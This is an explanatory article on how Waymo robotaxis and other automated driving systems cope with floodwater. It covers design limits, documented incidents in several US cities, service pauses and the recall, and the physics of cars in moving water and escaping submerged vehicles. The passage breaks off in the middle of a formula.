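# How driverless cars behave in urgent situations they were not trained for, such as rising floodwater

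## What a driverless car is built to handle, and what lies outside it

A driverless car runs on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits, with no human driver watching the road. A robotaxi is a driverless car for hire. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a fleet of them in American cities, and listed 3,791 vehicles in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. These systems learn much of their driving from recorded examples, which are plentiful for ordinary streets but scarce for emergencies. Emergencies are rare and varied, and some get worse by the minute. Flooding is well documented in public records because robotaxis met floodwater repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

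In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi with one passenger in the back seat has stopped at the bottom of a dip in the road in heavy rain. A stalled car blocks the lane ahead. The road behind climbs to dry ground, but the robotaxi can only get there by reversing up a lane where other cars may be coming down. The water is over the kerb and rising.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define a passenger as an occupant who has no role in operating the vehicle but may summon it and enter a destination. Unless they climb out, the passenger in the dip depends on the ADS and on anyone who can connect to it remotely.

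### The parts of an automated driving system

The traditional design is a chain of modules for perception, prediction, planning and control (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*). Cameras record images, while radar and lidar (which times laser pulses) measure distances. Perception software turns these raw signals into a list of the things around the car, each with a label, a position and a speed. For the robotaxi in the dip, the list might hold a stationary car six metres ahead, two kerbs and a wet road surface. It would include the depth of the water only if the designers had provided for it.

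The prediction module takes this list and estimates where each road user will go over the next few seconds. Water is not a road user, and a typical module does not forecast that it will be a few inches higher in five minutes. The planner uses the scene and the forecasts to generate possible paths, scores them for collisions, traffic law, comfort and progress, and selects one. With a stalled car ahead, possible traffic behind and no forecast for the water, staying put may well get the best score. The control module then converts the selected path into steering, braking and acceleration, many times a second.

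Fallback is the action an ADS takes when it can no longer drive normally because a part has failed or conditions have moved outside its design limits. The ADS stops trying to complete the trip as planned and instead plans how to end it.

Yu and colleagues list the loss of information between modules as a weakness of this design, and the dip shows how it can happen. The camera image may show the stalled car standing in water up to its hubcaps, which most human drivers would take as a warning about the depth. If perception passes on only "car, stationary", that clue never reaches the planner. Yu and colleagues also argue that the bottleneck in automated driving has shifted from perception to reasoning, though they don't claim that perception is solved. Even this qualified claim looks doubtful for floodwater, because a camera records the surface of the water and not the road underneath.

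California's definition of the driving task excludes scheduling trips and choosing destinations and waypoints. Whether to send a car down a particular street in a storm is therefore a separate question from how well the car drives there.

### Permitted conditions and learned conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an ADS is meant to work. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to identify the ODD and certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. Rain shows how hard it is to set that limit. Waymo's cars can navigate heavy rain, the Miami Herald reported, but the company may pause service in intense rain or when flash flooding is possible, so someone has to judge in advance when conditions are about to get that bad. In Atlanta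 in May 2026, roads were flooding before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, according to Waymo's account in Quartz (2026). The robotaxi in the dip could have driven in while conditions were within its ODD and still been there when they no longer were.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data on which a model was trained, so the model's past accuracy no longer predicts its accuracy now. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) defines this formally. It uses the density of the training examples, each an input x with its correct label y, to estimate a probability distribution p. A new example is OOD when p(x, y) < ε, where ε is some small threshold. A car on the road has only x, the camera image, without the correct label, so any monitor has to estimate unfamiliarity from partial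 information. According to *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023), accuracy on OOD inputs usually drops a good deal and the output no longer counts as reliable. The network still produces an output, though, and may label brown water over a road as "road" with a high score.

People describe an operational design domain (ODD) in words, such as "rain", "urban street" or "cyclists present". A training set consists of sensor readings, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the two as conceptually different. Each can cover conditions that the other lacks. For example, an ODD may fully permit night driving in heavy rain while the training data contain no footage of muddy runoff covering the lane markings on an unlit street. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that some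 of the data an ODD calls for is very difficult to collect. Rising floodwater is hard to record because doing so would endanger the test car and its occupant.

Freeways are an example of the reverse. State regulators barred Waymo's fleet from California freeways on 17 November 2026, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The order removed freeways from the permitted conditions in a day but did not change the networks, which had presumably been trained on a great deal of freeway driving.

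Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the relation as a map. Let W be everything the car could ever meet, C the part of W inside the ODD, and M the model's learned approximation of C. Their example is a traffic sign detector in a car built for Europe:

- A Chinese sign lies outside C. The manufacturer never undertook to handle it.
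- A rare European sign, present in only a few training images, lies inside C but outside M. The data were too thin.
- Another European sign was in the data, but the engineers tuned the training for the best overall score and the model never learned that sign. It lies in a hole within M, which the paper calls B.

Deep water on a road closed to the fleet is outside the conditions the car is permitted to drive in. Shallow brown water at dusk may be within them but nearly missing from the training data. Or the data may include plenty of flooded lanes that the finished model still labels as wet asphalt, because mistakes on them barely changed the average error during training. More footage helps when examples are scarce, but it may do little for this last problem, which comes from the training process or the structure of the model.

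No amount of footage will cover everything, because there is a long tail of events that are individually rare but so varied that some kind of rare event happens often. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that listing every conceivable driving situation is impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a thousand kinds of odd event, each occurring once in ten million miles, and that a fleet of 3,791 cars covers 100 miles per car per day. The fleet would meet any one kind, such as a car caught in an underpass filling with water, about once a month, but it would meet an odd event of some kind about 38 times a day.

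### Stopping, and asking for help

Fallback normally ends in a minimal risk condition (MRC), the stable, stopped state an ADS brings the car to when it cannot or should not continue the trip. For example, a car that loses a sensor and stops on the shoulder has reached an MRC. In a car with no driver, the ADS is responsible for reaching the MRC. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard known as J3016, assigns roles based on a system's design rather than its performance, so the ADS remains responsible even when it performs badly.

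In California's definition of an MRC, the only stated purpose of stopping is to reduce "the risk of a crash". The robotaxi in the dip is stopped, stable for the moment and unlikely to hit anything, so on a literal reading it may already satisfy the definition even though water is coming in under the doors.

A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term "MRC" in J3016 ambiguous. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving refers to a "mitigated" risk condition. In a comment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE says that the draft neither requires a report when a car reaches this condition in an unsafe place nor defines an unsafe place. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the draft will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

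In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the car while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps control of the driving. In California, a remote assistant may give the car information, revise its goals or alert it to the need for a minimal risk condition (MRC). Someone watching the robotaxi's cameras could confirm that the lane behind is clear and set a new goal at the top of the slope, and the ADS would then reverse the car there. A remote driver instead operates the steering and brakes in real time. The California DMV adopted this distinction after companies objected that an earlier draft did not match industry practice, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

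### Three situations that look alike from outside

When a driverless car does something useless or dangerous in an emergency, people usually say it had never seen anything like it, and sometimes they are right. If water bursts out of a manhole in front of a robotaxi and no training clip shows this, the images themselves are unusual, so a monitor that compares them with the training data might raise an alarm. Engineers can add examples afterwards, but until they do, the car needs a sensible default for scenes it cannot interpret.

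A new combination of familiar things is harder to detect. Rain, a dip, a stationary car and reflections on wet asphalt have each appeared in the training data thousands of times. Perception may label every one of them correctly and with justified confidence, yet nothing in the system represents the danger they pose together. Hodge and colleagues argue that OOD detection has to work at several levels, including the raw data, the interaction between road users and the way an environment changes. The system needs some way to infer that a car stalled at a low point in a storm is evidence of deep water, and more pictures of puddles would not help much with that. Yu and colleagues offer a simpler inference of the same type, that a child may follow a ball that rolls into the street.

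In other cases the designers foresaw the hazard and the sensors detected it, but the programmed response was wrong. Waymo's recall of May 2026 concerned untraversable water, meaning water too deep or too fast for a car to cross without stalling, floating or being swept away. On higher-speed roads, the cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a possibly untraversable flooded lane. An empty car had done this in San Antonio, and a better water detector would not have prevented it.

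The remedy depends on which of these has happened. A new scene needs examples and a safe default, a new combination needs tests and inference across several elements, and a hazard already foreseen needs a changed response. Another option is to keep the car away from the hazard, as Waymo did in the interim. According to the NHTSA filing, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded high-speed road, while it worked on a final fix. That is a reasonable short-term measure that protects the next passenger, but it doesn't help one whose car is already in a flooded dip.

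An observer on the street sometimes cannot tell whether a driverless car has met something new to it or is responding as programmed. On 18 November 2026, water spouted from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco and flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and could not find its way out. The spouting water may have been new to the system, or the system may have classified it correctly and stopped as programmed. In the second case, training the system on more footage of spouting manholes would not change its behaviour.

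### What changes when the water is rising

*Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* suggests the standard engineering response to an input that a network cannot handle, which is to hand over to a redundant branch with different training data or sensors, or to switch to an emergency mode that ends operation as soon as possible. This would be enough if time were unlimited, because the car could stop, ask a human and wait for the reply, and the only loss would be a late arrival.

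A robotaxi in the dip can lose its chance to escape while it waits for help. Its time budget runs from the first usable sign of danger to the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. Suppose the car can still reverse out for another ninety seconds, but a remote assistant needs two minutes to connect, look around and advise. Asking for help and waiting then has the same effect as deciding to stay in the water, even if no part of the system compared staying with leaving. Waiting is worthwhile only when the better information it brings outweighs the options lost in the meantime, and the ADS has to make that comparison while it is still unsure how deep the water is. Delay can also affect other road users, as when the car on Oak Street blocked one of the few lanes that traffic could still use.

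Yu and colleagues regard the gap between slow, deliberate reasoning and the millisecond demands of vehicle control as unresolved. Flooding leaves more time to respond than most emergencies. A model that needs several seconds to work through a scene is too slow when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, but it could easily finish within the minutes a flood allows. But those minutes start at the first usable sign of flooding, whether or not the ADS treats it as one. If the system has classified the scene as "stationary car, wet road", most of that time may be gone before it starts reasoning about the water.

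## What robotaxis have done in floodwater, and how operators keep them out

Robotaxis have got into trouble on flooded streets in at least four American cities since autumn 2025, and some of the incidents are better documented than others. In San Antonio the car was empty, but Waymo had to tell the federal regulator what the car had detected and how it had responded. One of the passengers in Atlanta was a newspaper videographer, who described her trip stop by stop. The incidents in Scottsdale and San Francisco are known largely from videos people posted, and a video shot from the pavement can't show how the software interpreted the water.

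### Scottsdale, autumn 2025

Passengers reportedly became trapped in a robotaxi in floodwater in Scottsdale, Arizona, in autumn 2025. The account is based on social media video. Such video can show that a car stood in water with people inside, but it does not establish whether the ADS had detected the water or whether the car slowed before entering it. "Trapped" could mean that the doors would not open, or that the passengers were reasonably reluctant to step out into moving water.

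The Scottsdale incident matters mainly because, if the report is right, there were people in the car. It would show that floodwater can threaten people as well as the company's property. The two robotaxis that fared worst in 2026, in San Antonio and Atlanta, were both empty.

### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

The San Antonio car was driving without a passenger on a road with a 40 mph limit when it reached a flooded section. In the recall filing, Waymo told NHTSA that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into a creek, according to The Watchers (2026), a natural hazards website. According to sources in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, this event led to the recall and nobody was hurt.

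By Waymo's account, the car detected the danger early enough to slow down, and the failure came afterward. NHTSA's description is less specific. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA wrote that the software might allow a car to slow and then drive into standing water. Someone reading only that sentence could easily assume that the car had missed the flood or noticed it too late.

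Waymo left the cause-of-defect field blank in its filing, so any explanation of the wrong response is a guess. The designers may have treated water as something to drive through slowly, with no point at which the car had to stop. They may have worried about rear-end collisions, since a car that stops suddenly in a 40 mph lane in heavy rain is itself a hazard. Or the system's estimate of the water's depth may have been uncertain, as the word "potentially" suggests, and it had no rule for that situation. A more precise estimate might have helped in that case, but the car would still have needed an instruction to stop whenever the estimate was poor.

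The car could probably have stopped before the water. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking from 40 mph at a fairly gentle 3 metres per second squared slows to 20 mph in about 40 metres and stops in about 53. Waymo does not give the reduced speed in the filing. But if the car had halved its speed by the time it reached the water, it would have needed only another 13 metres to stop, or it could have stopped before the water by braking slightly harder.

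Waymo changed its operations on the day of the event. On 20 April it applied an interim remedy to the whole fleet, without having to wait for owners to bring cars in, because it owns them all. On 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall the fifth- and sixth-generation systems produced from March 2022 onwards, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

That interim remedy narrowed the conditions in which the cars may drive. Waymo did not describe any change to how a car responds when it encounters floodwater. A car that encountered floodwater despite the new restrictions could therefore be expected to respond as the San Antonio car had, at least on a fast road. The restrictions were tested in Atlanta a month later.

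### Atlanta, 20 May 2026: the empty car

More than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta on 20 May, according to Witherite Law Group's *Waymo resumes service in Atlanta after flood pause*, which drew on local newspaper reporting. Fire officials found two unoccupied vehicles, one of them a Waymo, in a flooded street in the North Avenue corridor. Waymo said in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) that only one of its vehicles needed recovery, while the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others.

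Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo standing in Atlanta floodwater that came almost up to its headlights. Nobody was aboard, and Waymo later recovered the car. None of these accounts covers what the car detected. It may have seen the water, slowed and then driven on, as in the San Antonio failure, or it may never have classified the water as a hazard. These failures would need different fixes, and telling them apart would require Waymo's logs.

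Human drivers also got into trouble in the same storm. The Watchers reported that a passing couple rescued a woman stranded on top of her car on the connector, a freeway through the city. Footage of an abandoned robotaxi may therefore exaggerate the difference between robotaxis and human drivers, although there are no figures for how often each entered the water that afternoon.

### Atlanta, 20 May 2026: Rachael Knudsen's ride

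Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in a different Waymo in the southwest of the city. Her commute, normally 20 minutes, took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck in water three times.

The car first got stuck when it tried to reach safety by pulling over into a flooded church car park. This was ordinary fallback behaviour, and a car park is a sensible place to stop if the main worry is a collision. Knudsen said a customer service agent had to reverse the car out manually. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later added a correction from Waymo, whose spokesperson said staff can suggest manoeuvres and give the car information but cannot drive it remotely.

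About 15 minutes later, near Morehouse College, the car drove into a flooded road at what Knudsen described as normal speed. It jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes, and then drove out of the water by itself. This is the best-documented instance of a robotaxi getting itself out of a flood. It is unclear what changed while the car was stopped. The water may have dropped, or the software may have found a path it had earlier rejected.

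Near Mechanicsville, the car came to a flooded stretch of road under a bridge. Other vehicles were getting through in the left lane with little trouble, but the Waymo took the right lane, which had more water, and got stuck. An agent again had to help it reverse out. From the back seat, Knudsen could tell from the moving traffic that the left lane was probably passable. An ADS that tracks other vehicles only to avoid hitting them would detect the same traffic without using it to judge the water's depth.

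Knudsen received a notification that roadside support would arrive in 54 minutes. She spoke to a customer service representative, and an Uber with a human driver picked her up in about 20 minutes. Waymo said her robotaxi later continued without a tow. The company did not charge her for the trip and gave her credits for future rides. A 54-minute wait, though tolerable after a breakdown, would be far too long for a passenger in rising water.

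Knudsen's account differs from the San Antonio filing, in which the car slowed because it had detected the water. She told WSB-TV that her car didn't slow as much as she would have expected before it hit the water, and told her own newspaper that she was "taken aback" that it could not sense what was ahead. Her account is only suggestive, because a passenger can judge speed fairly well but can't see what the software has detected. But if her car did fail to detect the water, a fix that makes cars stop for water they have detected would not have helped her near Morehouse College.

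The depth of the water is also uncertain. Knudsen described a pool that was not especially deep but deep enough. The Watchers reported a flood line halfway up the door of the journalist's car after the water receded. These descriptions may refer to different stops.

The order of events is as troubling as any single stop. By the time it left the car park, the car had been in floodwater and a Waymo staff member had helped to get it out. That was firmer evidence of local flooding than any forecast, yet the trip continued, with the passenger aboard, into two more flooded places.

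### San Francisco, 18 November 2026

Waymo was better prepared for the storm that hit San Francisco in November. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents compiled from press reports. Some of its cars still ended up stopped in flooded streets.

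The robotaxi on Oak Street stopped in front of the spouting manholes at about 10:20 a.m., at the corner of Cole Street. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, complained to Waymo that the car was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. If she judged the depths correctly, this was roughly the reverse of Knudsen's third stop, when the Atlanta car went into the deeper lane and got stuck. Barmann also relayed reports of several stalled Waymos on the street that morning, but did not say whether anyone was inside them.

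Edward Frazer was certainly inside a robotaxi when he posted on X, at about the same time, that his trip from North Beach to Mission Bay had already lasted 90 minutes. The car had pulled over more than ten times when it met flooded streets. He could no longer get through to support, and guessed that too many people were calling. He said it was by far the worst of the about 500 rides he had taken.

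Frazer's car seems to have detected the water repeatedly, since it kept pulling over. In that respect it did better than Knudsen's. But pulling over only deals with the street immediately ahead. Each time the car set off again, it was still heading across a flooding city, and nothing in his account suggests that the system reassessed the trip as a whole. Floods also affect many cars at once, as his difficulty reaching support suggests, and a support team that can easily handle one stuck car a day may struggle with thirty in an hour.

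A second Waymo was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m., about forty minutes after the Oak Street car had stopped, and did not resume it that day. Firefighters also rescued two people from ordinary cars in floodwater further along Bayshore Boulevard at about 10:35.

### How the preventive system works

Operators mostly try to keep their cars away from places that may flood. Waymo starts by monitoring weather forecasts, which it combines with official alerts and other data. The National Weather Service issues a flash flood watch when flooding is possible, a warning when it is happening or about to happen, and advisories for less serious flooding. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper that these alerts are only one input to its monitoring.

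Public weather data can be a poor guide to conditions on a particular street, as Waymo (2022) noted when it introduced its own weather map. Weather stations are typically at airports, where they serve aviation, and conditions can differ even over the short distance from San Francisco's airport to the city's Sunset district. The station on Mount Umunhum, south of the Bay, stands at 3,553 feet, while most of the area's clouds lie between 1,500 and 2,500 feet, so it cannot observe them from below as a driver would. Flooding varies even more locally than weather because it also depends on slopes and drains, so a street may be under three feet of water when a nearby one is only wet.

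When the weather looks threatening, Waymo can restrict the map of permitted roads that its cars use to plan routes. If the company removes an underpass from the map, the cars go round it and don't have to assess whether the water there is too deep. In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2026), Waymo described "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur" during intense rain. This works best where the danger is well known. Barmann called the blocks around Harrison Street in San Francisco's Mission District notoriously flood-prone, so a map editor could have closed them days before 18 November, when the water there reportedly reached about three feet. It is much harder to predict that a church car park in Atlanta will flood, and the ADS may choose such a place to pull over only at the last moment.

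If an operator halves the number of cars on the road, roughly half as many should encounter deep water, and fewer passengers will be calling support at the same time. But the risk on each remaining trip stays the same.

The last resort is to pause the entire service. This stops new trips from starting, but it takes full effect only after cars on the road finish their trips or find somewhere to wait, and it doesn't help a car that is already stuck. Frazer said he had set off at about 8:50 a.m., more than two hours before the pause.

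All of these measures work only if the time between the trigger and the road becoming impassable is longer than the time it takes to get the cars off that road. Tides and large storms usually leave plenty of time. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo announced on Sunday 22 November that it would pause its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. the next day. Waymo cited public safety advisories and forecasts of exceptionally high tides and an atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air). The tides were not due to peak until Tuesday and Wednesday. A flash flood warning can also give enough time. At Christmas 2025, Waymo paused its Bay Area service because of a warning issued early that morning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

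### When the water comes first

In Atlanta, by contrast, the empty car was stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any alert. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the flood also came before any of Waymo's internal triggers could take effect. So the company can't blame the failure on slow official forecasters, because its own monitoring was meant to fill that gap and was also too slow. The restrictions introduced after San Antonio were in force, but they only work once something triggers them.

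Waymo could make its triggers more sensitive, but it would then pause service more often for storms that cause no flooding. Suppose heavy rain threatens a city on 30 days a year and streets flood on three of them. A company that paused on all 30 days would avoid the floods but lose 27 days of service for no benefit. If it waited for stronger evidence, it would keep most of those days, but it might not get that evidence until one of its cars was already standing in water.

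The fleet could provide earlier warning, because its cameras cover many streets at once. The first car to reach floodwater could close that road to the others within seconds. This would do little for the first car, but it might have prevented two of Knudsen's three stops. It is unclear whether Waymo's cars shared such warnings in May 2026. If they did, the warnings did not keep her car out of a second flooded place 15 minutes after the first.

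A burst water main can flood a road without any forecast or alert. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to this, and the company did not answer. Such a flood defeats every stage of the preventive system. The pipe may be under a street that has never flooded, so the map would still show the street as open, and on a dry day the whole fleet is likely to be out. Better forecasts would not help a car that handles floods only by staying away from storms. The first robotaxi to arrive has to deal with the water using its own sensors and rules, possibly with advice from a remote assistant.

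### What the pauses cost

Waymo has paused often, and sometimes for much longer than the flood itself lasted.

| Pause began | Where | What led to it | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Official flash flood warning | Not stated | KTVU |
| April 2026 | San Antonio | Empty car entered floodwater | Weeks; still no passengers on 13 May | The Washington Times |
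| 20 May 2026 | Atlanta | Cars stuck in flash floods | About a week | Witherite Law Group |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Cars stalled on flooded streets | Rest of the day | Barmann |
| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Storm and tide forecasts | Open-ended when announced | ABC News |

The shutdown in San Antonio was the longest in Waymo's history, The Washington Times reported, and the cars first returned to the streets without passengers. By 13 May, the city's riders had been without the service for about three weeks because of one empty car. Riders in Atlanta lost about a week of service because of an afternoon of heavy rain.

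One flood can also affect service far away. On 21 May, the day after the Atlanta storm, Waymo said it had halted service in Austin, Dallas and Houston as well as Atlanta. San Antonio was also paused, bringing the total to five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. By 25 May Semafor counted six. Atlanta was not the only reason for the pauses. Forecasters expected severe thunderstorms in Texas on 22 May and possible flash flooding along the Gulf Coast the next day, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in San Antonio amid weather concerns*. Bad weather over several cities on a holiday weekend is not unusual, but it was enough to shut down a large part of the company's network.

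Some lost rides matter less than others, and few people would argue that a robotaxi company should send its cars into a storm when the mayor is asking residents to stay at home. When Waymo paused service in San Francisco on 23 November, the city was asking people to avoid nonessential travel, and Mayor Daniel Lurie said he appreciated the decision. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the pause was open-ended.

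Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, has objected to relying on pauses, and there are good reasons to object. People still have to travel in bad weather, and many who cannot get a robotaxi will go in a car with a human driver on the same wet roads, as Knudsen did to finish her journey. Whether a pause makes the public safer overall therefore depends on how many trips people give up and how well the replacement drivers cope, and Waymo has given no figures on either when pausing service. Pauses also become more disruptive as more people rely on robotaxis. Losing a few hundred robotaxis for a week will barely affect a city, but the loss would be much more serious if many households had given up their cars, above all if people needed to leave a flooding district.

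Pausing service is clearly the right thing to do for now if a company's cars may drive into deep water. But a pause doesn't make the cars any more capable, so an operator that relies on pauses will need them again in the next storm.

### The final remedy

A lasting repair would change what the car does when it meets floodwater. Waymo said in its recall filing that it was developing a final remedy, but not what the remedy would change. In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA listed the remedy as "not supplied" and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. It is unconfirmed whether Waymo has since filed that report.

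To fix the defect, a car that detects water it may not be able to cross on a faster road would probably have to stop before reaching it or turn away, instead of only slowing down. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that its engineers were working on software updates to improve the fleet's performance around heavily flooded roads, and those updates could go further. A new stopping rule would address what happened in San Antonio. It would help less with Knudsen's ride, where the car may not have recognised the water and had picked one of the flooded places to pull over.

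Waymo has been quicker to address freeway construction zones, the subject of a separate recall. It described a finished software remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Floodwater may be a harder problem. Cones and barriers are made to be seen, but the depth of brown water is hard to judge from its surface, and a car that stopped for every large puddle would be a nuisance in any city with ordinary rain.

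The cars in San Francisco may have behaved in November just as they would have in April, so their behavior is not clear evidence of the final remedy. The Oak Street car stopped in front of the water and Frazer's kept pulling over, as cars with a stricter rule might. But both were on city streets, and the recall concerned faster roads, where the old software slowed without stopping.

Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by the end of November, nearly 700 more than the flood recall covered in May, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo told NHTSA that newly produced vehicles operate under the latest restrictions, so the added cars should at least have the interim protection. NHTSA requires eight quarterly reports on the recall, followed by three annual ones.

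## How long a person in a flooding car has, and how they get out

The accounts of the robotaxi floods in Scottsdale, San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco mention no deaths. Human drivers have a longer and much worse record. The National Weather Service says more than half of all US flood deaths are vehicle-related. One of its leaflets (2018) gives the same share for people who drove or walked into floodwater, so the share for drivers alone may be somewhat lower.

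The number of people who die in cars in floods each year is uncertain. *Vehicle submersion* (McDonald and Giesbrecht, 2013), a review of research on sinking cars, cites 1,185 American flood deaths between 1969 and 1981, or about 91 a year. Records gave the cause of only 190 of these deaths, 80 of which happened in cars. If the other deaths followed the same pattern, about 38 people a year died in cars in floods, but this estimate is rough and decades old. According to the University of Manitoba, about 400 people a year die in submerged vehicles in North America, but that figure also includes people whose cars skid off dry roads into rivers or fall through ice.

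Floods in Texas killed 216 people in 140 vehicle incidents between 1950 and 2004, and McDonald and Giesbrecht report that most of the drivers had deliberately driven onto a flooded road or bridge. A robotaxi passenger does not make that choice, and may not be looking at the road when the car reaches the water.

### How water moves a car

Water first slows a moving car, which has to push it aside, and in many cars it also stops the engine. Once the water reaches the floor, the air in the cabin starts to lift the car. Waymo's cars are electric and have no engine to flood, but water lifts them too.

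In *Vehicle Stability Testing for Flood Flows* (2017), Smith, Modra and colleagues put a Toyota Yaris in a tank, raised the water and measured the force needed to winch the car sideways. The car was 4.3 metres long and 1.69 metres wide, and weighed about 1,105 kg with a small driver.

If the car were a sealed box of the same length and width, each centimetre of water above its floor would lift about 73 kg off the tyres. With its floor 15.5 cm off the ground, the box would float in about 31 cm of water. The real car floated only in deeper water, presumably because water fills the wheel arches and engine bay.

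In the tank, the small car's grip began to fall quickly at a depth of about 0.2 metres, and its rear wheels were off the ground at 0.6 metres. For a 2.5-tonne Nissan Patrol, a large four-wheel drive, those depths were about 0.45 and 0.95 metres. The rear lifts first because the engine's weight holds the front down. In a current, the car then tends to swing round on its front wheels and may roll off the road into deeper water.

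Smith and colleagues express the balance of forces as a condition. A car stays in place as long as

µ(W − B − L) > ½ρAC<sub>D</sub>v²

The left side is the grip of the tyres, where W is the car's weight, B the buoyancy, L any extra lift from water striking the car, and µ the friction between tyre and road. The right side is the push of the current, where ρ is the density of water, A the area of the car's side under water, C<sub>D</sub> a drag coefficient that depends on the car's shape and the flow, and v the speed of the water. Rising water reduces the grip and increases the push.

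The speed of the water strongly affects whether a car stays in place. At a depth of 0.4 metres, the winch needed 2.8 kilonewtons, about the weight of 280 kg, to drag the back of the Yaris sideways on clean concrete. The Patrol's tyres had a friction coefficient of 0.75 on that surface. For a flooded road with mud and debris, the engineers used 0.3, which would leave the Yaris about 1.1 kilonewtons of grip at the back. In tests on a 1:18 model, scaled up to full size, water about 0.38 metres deep pushed on the rear with 0.3 kilonewtons at 1 metre per second and 1.4 kilonewtons at 2 metres per second. On the muddy road, the car would therefore hold at 1 metre per second, about walking pace, but swing round at 2 metres per second.

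*Appropriate Safety Criteria for Vehicles* (Shand, Cox and colleagues, 2011) uses this kind of evidence to propose the limits below for Australian Rainfall and Runoff, Australia's national flood guidelines. The last column follows from the depth-times-speed limit.

| Type of car | Limit in still water | Limit on depth × speed | Depth limit at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small passenger car | 0.3 m | 0.3 m²/s | 0.15 m |
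| Large passenger car | 0.4 m | 0.45 m²/s | about 0.22 m |
| Large four-wheel drive | 0.5 m | 0.6 m²/s | 0.3 m |

Shand and colleagues say no car should be in water moving faster than 3 metres per second, however shallow. They set that limit partly to protect people who abandon their cars and have to stand in the current.

They called these limits interim and warned that the limits stretched the available data. The later tank tests partly support them. Both test cars were more stable than the limits imply, but Smith and colleagues kept the limits for small cars and large four-wheel drives because real floods are rougher than a laboratory tank and some cars are lighter or lower than the Yaris. They did not test a large passenger car, probably the class closest to a robotaxi.

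American public guidance gives similar figures. The National Weather Service leaflet warns that 12 inches (0.3 metres) of moving water can carry off a small car, and 18 to 24 inches an SUV, van or truck. Its *Turn Around, Don't Drown* page adds that a vehicle can lose contact with the road in six inches. UNSW's *How floodwaters can turn cars into death traps* (2016) reported that water 15 cm deep, flowing at 3.6 km/h, moved the Yaris, but that figure looks too pessimistic. In the full results published a year later, the car still had nearly all its grip at that depth, and even a much faster current pushed on it with less force than the tyres could resist.

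Smith and colleagues discourage drivers from using the limits to decide whether to cross, because the speed of floodwater is as hard to judge as its depth. They advise staying out of floodwater altogether.

### Once the car floats

A floating car is far more dangerous than one standing in water. According to McDonald and Giesbrecht, when Hurricane Floyd flooded North Carolina in 1999, the death rate was 91% where water swept the vehicle away and 25% where the vehicle stayed put. Those percentages come from only 19 incidents.

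Most of what researchers know about escape comes from experiments in which they put cars into deep water, some with people inside. At the University of Manitoba, McDonald and Giesbrecht ran more than 100 submersions, 97 of them with human subjects. One car stayed visible at the surface for 150 seconds, but the water reached the bottom of its side windows after 63 seconds. Until then, the occupants could open a window and climb out. After that, the water pressed the glass against the frame and the windows would not open, although the car was still afloat.

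In one trial, three adults who knew what to expect took 53 seconds to get out through a single window with a child-sized dummy. They would have had ten seconds left in the car that allowed 63 seconds for escape. In an earlier American study, four divers, each using a separate window, got out within ten seconds.

Doors are a poor way out of a floating car because the pressure of the water rises with depth. If the water stands a height h above the bottom of a door of width w, and the cabin is dry, the total force on the door is

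F = ½ρgwh²

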